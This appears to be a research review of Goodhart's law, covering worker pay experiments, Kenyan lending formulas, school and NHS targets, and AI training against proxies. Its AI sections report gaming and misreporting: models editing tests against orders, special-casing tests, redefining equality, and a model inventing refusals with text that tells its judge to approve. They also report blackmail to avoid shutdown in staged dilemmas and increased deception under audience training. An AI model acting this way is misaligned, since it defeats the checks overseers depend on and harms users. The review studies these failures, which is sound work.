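Each added criterion also gives rivals another way to compete. Manheim expects agents to find it easier and more rewarding to manipulate factors that others aren't yet manipulating, and a new criterion is such a factor. John and colleagues see this in admissions and hiring, where selectors add extracurricular activities or new citation measures once the old criteria have inflated. Smaldino and McElreath tested breadth unusually directly, with a simulation that scored labs on replications as well as new findings. The extra criterion slowed the decline in research methods but didn't stop it.

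Keeping the rule secret does little to prevent this kind of selection. The labs in the simulation don't know what the rule rewards, but their methods still deteriorate because the winners' habits spread. Human judgement doesn't remove the problem either. Braganza counts expert opinion as a proxy whenever it ends in a competitive ranking, because whatever sways the experts then determines who survives.

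Randomness can help, because it weakens the link between the score and survival. A pure lottery for research money would stop favouring careless labs without favouring careful ones. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a later study of the same problem, finds that modified lotteries can slow the decline. These lotteries typically draw from applicants who have met some standard, so their value depends on whether that standard measures rigour.

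Vague rules also make it harder for agents to stay within a shared limit. If ten agents share a limit of 50, the rule "Take no more than 5" lets them reach exactly that total. Under "Take a reasonable amount", each has to guess. Suppose their guesses spread evenly from one unit below the intended amount to one unit above it. If the designer intends 5, the total exceeds the limit half the time. If the designer intends 4.5, that happens only about once in 400 times, but the group gives up roughly a tenth of what it could have achieved. This lower risk depends on the agents' errors cancelling out. If they all copy one agent's reading of the rule, the total exceeds the limit a quarter of the time, even when the designer intends 4.5.

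## Experiments with people paid or judged on a measure

The ten agents in that example guessed honestly at what a vague rule meant. Real people might instead take as much as they could defend, or quit. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning people to different pay rules and checking all of their work, including the parts that earned no pay.

### Effort follows the reward

The multitask model predicts that people paid for one part of their work will neglect the rest. Nuno-Ledesma (2020), in *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts*, tested this in a laboratory with participants who divided their effort between two activities. Each activity added to both a performance score and quality, but in different proportions. The score set the participant's pay, while only the employer wanted quality. Baker's angle between the score and quality was 17 degrees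 in one group and 71 degrees in the other. By Baker's formula, the first angle allows 91 per cent of the possible surplus and the second 11 per cent, even with no noise.

In the 71-degree group, one activity did about seven times as much for quality as the other but added only a fifth as much to the score. Participants favoured the activity that added more to the score, as the model predicts. But when Nuno-Ledesma cut the piece rate in the 17-degree group to about a third of its best level, participants worked less, though still harder than the pay justified, and the employer's profit fell by less than the model predicted. If that holds elsewhere, a designer who has a fairly good measure loses little by attaching only a small bonus to it.

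Those participants could misdirect their effort but couldn't fake anything. In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2019) made faking possible. Groups of four worked at a computer task and shared the proceeds. Any worker could inflate their own recorded output, but doing so froze their screen for 30 seconds. When shares depended on recorded output, almost everyone inflated it, and workers spent 13.8 per cent of their time with a frozen screen. When all four got equal shares, they spent 2.0 per cent of their time that way, and the group produced 28.7 per cent more. When workers couldn't inflate their output, groups paid by output produced more than groups with equal shares.

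The frozen screens explain only about half of that 28.7 per cent, since workers on equal pay had about 14 per cent more working time. The other workers must also have produced less per minute of working time. Corgnet and colleagues argue that inflation weakens the incentive to work, because a worker's share then depends less on real output.

Hiring people with more ability wouldn't have helped. Workers who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an intuitive answer before giving it, produced more than others when nobody could inflate the record. When workers could inflate it, the high scorers inflated it more and produced less.

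### A piece rate that improved quality

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, got a different result in a real job. They hired temporary workers for two days to fill envelopes for a charity appeal, without telling them they were in an experiment. Some earned $9 an hour. Others earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. Staff who didn't know how each worker was paid then checked every envelope.

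| | Hourly wage (35 workers) | Piece rate (31 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Critical errors per 100 envelopes | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Other packing errors per 100 envelopes | 47 | 35 |
| Recording errors per 100 envelopes | 49 | 20 |

A critical error, such as sending a letter to the wrong household, would almost certainly lose the donation. Recording errors came from a slow, dull check of each address against a long list, the sort of work a piece rate should lead people to skip. Yet workers on the piece rate made fewer than half as many recording errors as hourly workers, and the difference remained after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. The gap in critical errors is less certain, because the number varied so much among the hourly workers that one very careless person probably accounts for most of the gap.

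Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute the result to temporary workers' uncertainty about how closely a new employer will check their work. An employer who takes the trouble to count envelopes may also look inside them, so workers take the piece rate as a warning that their work may be inspected.

They tested this explanation on 180 students, who played managers and workers. Only a quarter of the managers could detect poor quality and fine the worker for it. When a computer chose the pay scheme at random, workers chose high quality about 20 per cent of the time under a piece rate and 50 per cent under a flat wage, much as the multitask model predicts. When managers chose the scheme, workers chose high quality 80 per cent of the time under a piece rate and 30 per cent under a flat wage. (All four figures come from sessions in which people kept the same role throughout.) Workers were right to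 take a piece rate as a sign that the manager could catch poor work, since more than nine in ten piece rates came from managers who could.

The piece rate also paid more, about $10.60 an hour at the usual speed, so workers might have taken more care out of gratitude. To test this, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues surprised another 27 workers with $18 an hour and compared them with 28 on the normal wage. The higher pay made no clear difference to output or errors.

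The warning explanation fits the laboratory results better than it fits the envelope experiment. According to the theory, the piece rate should have raised quantity as well as quality, but workers who earned 20 cents for each envelope filled no more of them. If the piece rate didn't lead workers to put more effort into quantity, the experiment can't show much about whether it took effort away from anything else. In the laboratory, workers improved quality because they expected fines for poor work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument concerns work that nobody can check, so neither result contradicts it.

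Earlier field studies had similarly mixed results. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues list three that found comparable quality under piece rates and fixed pay, and two that found a trade-off. Workers in one of the first three knew they would be fined for poor workmanship. One of the other two was of bus drivers who had worked for the same employer long enough to learn what it didn't check. Nuno-Ledesma describes a more recent field experiment by Hong and colleagues, in which workers increased the output they were paid for at the expense of quality that was hard to measure.

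Field studies tend to come from workplaces where the loss of quality is mild, because researchers need good data on quality to detect a loss, and a manager with the same data could have paid for quality. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues got around this by paying for checks that no employer would buy.

### Random rewards and vague promises

In Ederer and colleagues' theory, risk-averse people should balance their effort across tasks when they don't know which task will count. But uncertain pay might also lead them to work less. If so, a designer who randomises would improve how people divide their effort but reduce the total.

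Some evidence suggests that risk discourages effort. Zubanov's *Risk aversion and effort in an incentive pay scheme with multiplicative noise* studied 85 students whose pay depended on effort multiplied by luck, so working harder put more at stake. The more risk-averse students worked less, though a performance target weakened that link. But González-Jiménez's *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities* (2021) argues from a model and an experiment that random contracts can strongly motivate people who misjudge probabilities. Someone who treats a small chance of a prize as larger than it is will work harder for it than the odds warrant.

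In *Ambiguity in Performance Pay*, Cooper and Johnson (2013) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, and offered some of them contracts that didn't fully explain how pay would depend on performance. Modest ambiguity made people less likely to accept a contract, and every kind of ambiguous contract made those who had accepted more likely to quit.

Ambiguity also changed who took the job. A clear piece rate improved performance compared with a fixed wage, mainly because it attracted people who were good at the task. Under an ambiguous contract, able people were no more likely to accept than anyone else, and the improvement disappeared. In another summary of the work, Johnson and Cooper say that ambiguity did not affect performance. The two accounts may be compatible if ambiguity leaves each person's effort about the same but changes who does the work.

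These contracts were vague about how much a person would earn, and there was only one task to do. The experiment therefore measured how much vagueness hurts recruitment, but could not test whether it prevents gaming. A school that replaced its published pay scale with "we reward good teaching" might have the same trouble attracting good teachers, but those it hired might still teach a wider range of skills.

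Accounting provides a fairer test of vague standards. A precise rule might say that a company must report a lease as a debt if the lease covers at least 75 per cent of the asset's life, so a company can avoid reporting the debt by arranging a lease that covers 74 per cent. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked financial executives to classify a lease, and those given a less precise standard reported less aggressively than those given a precise one. One likely reason is that an executive who stays just inside a precise threshold can easily defend the decision, while one who stretches a vague standard has to justify it to an auditor. If so, vagueness reduces aggressive reporting only because someone competent will judge the result.

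Corgnet and colleagues tested judgement more directly in a second experiment, with groups of three workers and a manager. The manager could watch recorded output in real time and, in some groups, decide each worker's pay at the end of the period. Workers inflated their records less than in the first experiment, and mostly by the smallest amount possible. This was to their advantage, because small exaggerations raised a worker's pay and larger ones lowered it. Managers also tied pay less closely to recorded output when they knew that workers could inflate it. Groups paid at the manager's discretion still produced significantly less when workers could inflate their records than when they couldn't.

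### Hiding the rule in Kenya

The largest test of secrecy comes from Nairobi. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) gave 1,557 people a phone app modelled on those of Kenyan lenders, which use applicants' phone activity to decide how much to lend. The app recorded calls, texts, battery charging and much else. In some weeks it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed from this activity that the user was, for example, a high earner.

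Some participants saw only that offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what each extra call or text would earn them. Among those who saw the formula, 75.4 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with only 38.5 per cent among those who did not. Participants who had to guess the formula seem to have been wrong at least as often as right.

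Björkegren and colleagues compared two kinds of formula. The standard one used whichever behaviours had best predicted the characteristic before anyone had a reason to change them. For the other, they first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, such as the number of texts they sent, and so learned how easily people could change each. They then chose the formula that would predict best after people had responded to it. The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to guess:

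| Formula | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard formula's error by 23 per cent. Replacing the hidden standard formula with a disclosed, adjusted one would raise the error by only 9 per cent, so the adjusted formula could provide nearly 60 per cent of the benefit of secrecy while being open to everyone. When both formulas are disclosed, the adjusted formula's advantage is statistically significant for all the characteristics taken together, but not for income alone.

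Both formulas used at most three behaviours with exact weights, so neither was broad or fuzzy. The standard income formula rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The adjusted one kept most of the weight on calls, which cost money, and cut the penalty on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which people found harder to manipulate. Resistance to manipulation depended on how hard each component was to fake rather than on the number of components.

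Designers may not be able to guess which components those are. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, the manipulation costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Dropping every behaviour that is easy to manipulate is also risky, because some of those behaviours, such as the average battery level of a person's phone, are among the best predictors.

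Adding a component to a measure can also give people something new to fake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an experiment in Indonesia in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent, apparently to look poorer.

The Kenyan formulas were weak to begin with, because phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. The experiment therefore shows how much manipulation degrades a poor measure, and a good measure could lose more accuracy.

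### Two-day jobs and ten-dollar prizes

The Nairobi experiment was an easy test of secrecy, because participants got a new challenge each week and nobody faced a hidden formula after seeing the disclosed version for the same characteristic. A real lender's customers can keep trying. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a news report of a fraudster who spent several months studying one lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. To make up for some of the experience participants lacked, the researchers held focus groups to find the best ways of changing each behaviour and discussed such methods with every participant at the start, according to the 2020 version of their paper. But a customer facing a secret rule also has to discover which behaviour to change, and these discussions didn't teach that.

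Time could also undo the benefit of the piece rate. Temporary workers took more care because they thought somebody might be checking. After a year in the job, they would know whether anybody was. If nobody was, the recording errors would probably return, as the study of bus drivers suggests.

The experimenters also supplied the means of gaming. Corgnet and colleagues put the option to inflate output on every worker's screen, with no risk of dismissal for using it. Their figure of 13.8 per cent therefore doesn't indicate how much time employees waste in an ordinary office, where a worker has to think of the trick and might lose the job over it. The comparison between pay schemes does apply outside the experiment, though it could change with the stakes. In the Kenyan experiment, the average payment of about $4 a week was close to the size of a typical phone loan at the time, but nobody's career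 depended on it.

People don't always game a measure more in longer and more serious settings. At work they have reputations and often professional standards, which a laboratory largely removes. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suspect that their $18 wage had so little effect because the workers were already doing their best to get more jobs from the agency. Most of these experiments also leave out the slow selection in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, where successful labs multiplied and unsuccessful ones closed. Cooper and Johnson came closest by letting people refuse the job or leave, and much of what they found was about who stayed.

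### Mistaking the measure for the goal

In all of these experiments, people who game a measure know that it differs from the goal. Accounting researchers have also studied people who lose sight of the difference. A company that wants satisfied customers may track a survey score, and its managers may come to treat the score as if it were satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, call this surrogation. Appeals to honesty can't correct it, because a manager who begs customers for top marks sincerely believes the strategy requires this.

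Pay makes surrogation worse, but surrogation can occur without pay. *Surrogation*, a seminar paper, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers act as though it were the objective. Removing the bonus, the usual recommendation based on the multitask model, therefore won't always solve the problem.

Wider coverage does seem to help. In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in translation*, found less surrogation among managers paid on several measures of the same strategic aim than among those paid on one. A manager with a survey score, a count of complaints and a rate of repeat purchases can see that none of them is customer satisfaction, particularly when they disagree. In the multitask model, coverage helps for a different reason, which is that each new measure rewards a neglected task. Reducing surrogation could be worthwhile even if the new measures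 are as easy to game as the old one, though managers who understand the goal better won't necessarily serve it. Choi and colleagues (2013) also found that managers who had helped to select the strategy were less prone to surrogation, a remedy that requires no new measures.

Nguyen's idea of value capture concerns what people care about, not only what they believe a number stands for. A person starts with rich values that are hard to put into words, enters a setting that offers a simpler, usually numerical version, and comes to live by that version. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about the steps and walk on a sore knee. In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen compares this with games, where players also chase points but choose which game to play and can forget the points when it ends.

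Nguyen argues that value capture can be harmful even when the measure is accurate. An institution needs a measure that means the same thing to everybody, so it can't fit the measure to one person's life. People who adopt the measure as their own value let the institution decide what matters to them. A surrogating manager need not do this, and can mistake survey scores for the company's strategy without caring about them outside work.

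It is less clear that adopting a simple standard usually leaves people worse off. A new runner may need a weekly distance target to keep going long enough to discover what else running offers. To distinguish this from value capture, we would want to know whether the runner is better off. Asking the runner can't settle that, because people whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values.

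Value capture is also hard to detect. A student who works only for grades may have stopped caring about the subject, or may love it but need a scholarship, and both will behave the same way while the scholarship depends on grades. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to remove the reward and see who kept pursuing the measure. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, for example, couldn't have seen this, because their workers left when the two days were over.

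## Experiments with AI systems trained on a measure or competing for one

Researchers can train a language model on one measure, then return to the same saved copy and train it again on a different measure or for longer. They can't restart a worker in the same way to test a different bonus. With a model, they can also set the optimisation pressure as a number and score the results on a separate audit measure.

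The measure is often a reward model, a language model trained on comparisons of two answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers use its score as a proxy for what people want because asking people to judge every answer would be slow and expensive.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. OpenAI measures the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n it is

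KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 4 answers applies a pressure of 0.6, choosing from 1,000 applies 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 applies 10.0. To apply much more pressure, developers use reinforcement learning, which changes the model to produce high-scoring answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used both methods to plot Goodhart's law as a curve. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

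As the pressure increased, the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β brings an earlier decline. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Under that formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaked. For reinforcement learning, the figure is about 7.4 times. A developer who goes somewhat past the peak therefore loses only part of the gain.

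Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, optimisation improved the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. Penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour did no more than stopping optimisation earlier would have. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy couldn't have made the gold score fall, so heavy-tailed errors or another Goodhart mechanism must have contributed.

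Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much data a given amount of pressure requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, answers vary in quality with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Then

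gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

If one possible answer in a hundred is relevant, the gain from 300,000 comparisons can't exceed 4.2 standard deviations, and pressure beyond a KL divergence of 8.7 can't raise that limit. Ten times as much data raises it only to 4.7. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. They recommend increasing the pressure only in line with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their formula gives an upper limit on what a developer can gain, but it doesn't predict how far quality will fall if the developer applies too much pressure.

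### Passing the tests without doing the task

Unit tests can score a computer program without a reward model, since each test checks exactly whether the program gives the right output for a given input. But they are a narrow measure, and a model can pass them without writing a correct program.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models exploit tests. They altered existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In one task, for example, the correct answer was 2 but the test required 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by exploiting the test.

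When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, passed 76 per cent of the larger tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the smaller ones. Some models edited the tests despite an order not to. Others wrote programs that recognised the test and returned the expected result, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. These tasks had no honest way to pass, so the figures don't measure how often models exploit ordinary tests. Zhong and colleagues studied models that had already been trained, and didn't train any on the faulty tests.

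Several changes reduced the problem without altering what the tests measured:

| Change | Model | Impossible tasks passed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions, smaller tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions, larger tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty test, larger tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty test, larger tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |
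| One attempt instead of several with feedback, larger tasks | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The option to report a fault had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but models could still use the other tricks.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero. This was almost bound to happen, because a model that can't see a faulty test has little chance of guessing the wrong answer that would pass it, so the result is weak evidence for secrecy. Hiding the tests also made the models worse at the original tasks with correct tests, because they could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes.

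### Rubrics that reward saying more

Many answers can't be checked exactly. For these, developers may write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and have another model mark which criteria an answer meets. A rubric for a medical question might give points for naming a drug's main side effects and for advising a visit to a doctor. A rubric can cover several qualities of an answer while keeping each criterion fairly definite.

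Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

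With the weak grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The grader often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or touched on the right topic without making the required point. Before training, it had agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria, so someone who checked it only then might have thought it good enough. With the strong grader, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

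Using a better grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. On the medical questions, judges who used the rubrics preferred the model trained with the strong grader over the untrained model 85.8 per cent of the time. When the same three judges rated the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model 78.4 per cent of the time. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

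About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 per cent rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The facts an answer should contain are easy to list, but nobody can list every way it could be misleading or bloated. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This resembles the school that drops music, except that the rubrics gave the neglected qualities a little weight. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

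*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model doesn't keep optimising the same list. This may stop the model from relying on a few badly graded criteria but, like the school's random draw of subjects, it can't protect anything missing from the full list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training, which could help with omissions if the repair process finds them.

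### Judgement by another model

A developer can also ask a model to judge an answer's overall quality, without writing a rubric for each question. This measure is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what the judge rewards. In principle, the judge can also consider everything a rubric leaves out.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that scored answers immediately with judges that reasoned first. Both kinds learned from the scores of a larger gold judge, and afterwards agreed with it about equally well on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues then used each kind to train other models.

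Training against the judges that didn't reason produced the familiar pattern, in which the training score rose while the gold score began to fall. Training against the reasoning judges raised the gold score to a very high level. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one of these models had learned to invent reasons for declining requests and then add text telling the judge that declining was correct. This fooled both the gold judge and the judge on a public benchmark, where this small model beat a much stronger one about 90 per cent of the time in creative writing.

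Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the judge's instructions to guard against manipulative answers. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't make them good enough to train on either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise and biases towards features such as length, flattery and self-praise. Optimisation can raise the score through these biases while quality stays the same or falls.

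The vagueness that people see in such a judge gives little protection, because the judge applies much the same hidden rule every time. A system in training can discover that rule through repeated attempts, as a student probably could if one teacher graded a million of their essays. In the longest of these runs, the judge graded more than a million answers.

### What a stand-in for the goal can prove

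In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model produced all the labels, so it was the goal by definition. The fall in its score showed that a proxy can fail merely because it has learned a standard imperfectly from examples. OpenAI acknowledges that people's preferences may also miss what matters, a source of error the experiment leaves out.

Other experiments use a strong judge as a stand-in for real quality, so their results call for more caution. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias in the judge shifts its whole curve by a constant, so it can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. But some biases grow during training. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will overrate a model more as its answers get longer. If two judges' scores move in opposite directions, at least one judge has become less accurate during training, and it is usually reasonable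 to suspect the one used to train the model.

If both scores rise, the model may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that the judges share. Liu and colleagues could tell which only by reading the answers. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with tempting shortcuts planted in them, used two models to judge whether an AI agent had exploited a shortcut. The two models agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs. People then labelled some deliberately difficult cases. The models agreed with each other on 23 of these, but the human label matched theirs on only 18 of the 23. The models would do better on typical cases, but their agreement did not prove them right.

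### Specific and general instructions

Developers can also train a model on written principles, but they must decide how detailed to make them. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They gave a language model pairs of answers and a principle, and asked it which answer fitted the principle better. They then used its choices to train a preference model, which works like a reward model.

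In one comparison, Kundu and colleagues kept the questions and answers the same and changed only the principles. One set targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The other consisted of nine versions of an instruction to prefer whatever was best for humanity. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on several of the targeted traits. They did worst on whether an AI should insist on an identity of its own, leading to the right choice only about 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because that trait's connection to the good of humanity is less obvious. On ordinary harmful content, which neither set mentioned, the general principles did better than the specific ones.

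That fits what one would expect of broad and narrow measures, but the general principles worked on the targeted traits only in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. A phrase such as "best for humanity" is useful only to a judge that already has a good idea of what it means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model fills in such a phrase from its training data, which may favour some points of view in ways that are hard to detect before the model is used. Detailed principles also gave Kundu and colleagues finer control over particular harms. The models mostly chose between written answers, so the tests measured what they would say more than what they would do.

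Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked at actions, though in fictional settings. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes misbehaved in staged dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much material it fell to about 1 per cent.

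Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so the test became less useful for finding problems. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on such dilemmas. The model almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

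Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations that looked quite different from the test. In these, the AI advised users on their ethical problems but faced no dilemma of its own. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations matched the test result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model did better on the separate audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

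These results suggest that teaching a model reasons works better than drilling it on one kind of case, but they don't show that breadth alone caused the improvement. The advice conversations also contained unusually good answers, which a model had rewritten to fit Anthropic's principles. Without that rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent, so broad material of ordinary quality would have achieved little. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward if later training encouraged it.

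### Competing for an audience

All of these models were scored by a grader, but a company may want its model to win customers from a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this with two small language models that wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and another language model played 20 people who said which they preferred. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions and, in one form of the training, also on the simulated audience's comments. They used a separate model to check the messages for deception and other harms.

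The table shows the results of training with comments. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of the time.

| Task and harm | Model | Wins against the untrained version | Harmful messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
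| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, and the training never directly rewarded deception. Harm still increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that they checked. The types of harm also included populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The largest relative increase they report, 188.6 per cent, amounts to about three more misleading posts in every hundred.

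The advantage in sales carried over to people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, about six percentage points above an even split. If the pitches they saw were typical, only about 2.6 per cent misrepresented the product. Even if all of those had won, they would account for little more than one of the six points. Most of the gain must then have come from pitches that passed the check, with the extra deception as a side effect. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning almost no extra customers.

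El and Zou's results also depended on how they described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but on average, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The experiment shows what can happen when an audience's choices decide which messages a model learns from, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained to please an audience that had no alternative. Each model also learned from contests between its own drafts, so no rival was changing its tactics in response. A real market could be worse, because sellers can copy one another's tricks, or better, because customers can look up the facts and stop buying from a seller who misleads them. But as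 El and Zou point out, customers may increasingly leave their shopping to AI assistants, and a seller could then train its model on the same kind of buyer it will face.

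## Schools, hospitals and rankings under published targets

El and Zou could compare each trained model with an untrained copy of itself. Researchers studying schools and hospitals have no such copy, so they need another way to work out what would have happened without the target. They can check the results against an audit measure, look for results that cluster at a threshold, or make a comparison with a similar place that had no target.

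### Test scores and cheating in Chicago

When scores rise after officials start judging schools by a test, pupils may have learned more, teachers may have coached them for that particular test, or somebody may have changed the answers. Teachers have little reason to coach pupils for an audit test, a separate test on which nothing depends. If scores rise by 10 points on the target test and by 4 on a comparable audit test, only about 4 points of the gain carry over to other tests. In Kentucky in the 1990s, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that scores on the state's high-stakes test rose much faster than the state's scores on a national test with no stakes. Not all of such a gap is gaming, because two tests never cover quite the same material, and a school may have rightly concentrated on what the state wanted it to teach.

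Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched for cheating in Chicago by looking for classrooms where scores jumped unexpectedly and the answer sheets also looked odd. For example, many pupils might give the same block of answers, or get the hardest questions right and easy ones wrong. In such classrooms, the gain usually shrinks or reverses the following year. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The Chicago Reporter had published an earlier estimate of theirs, about 2 per cent for 1993 to 1999. The method would probably miss a teacher who corrected only one or two answers per pupil.

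Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, but by the earlier estimate it explained no more than 10 per cent of the city's gains in test scores. The rest could have come from learning or coaching, and detecting cheating doesn't show which.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

In 2001 the government began to publish star ratings for the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). A trust got zero to three stars based on about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" mattered far more than the rest. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror", because managers with poor results could lose their jobs. Twelve hospitals got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

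Ambulance trusts joined the system in 2002. Their main target was to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, counted how many of the 31 or 32 English trusts met this and other standards:

| Standard | Role in the ratings | 2000–01 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
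|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 | 26 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

The last figure in the bottom row covers only the six months after the government dropped that target.

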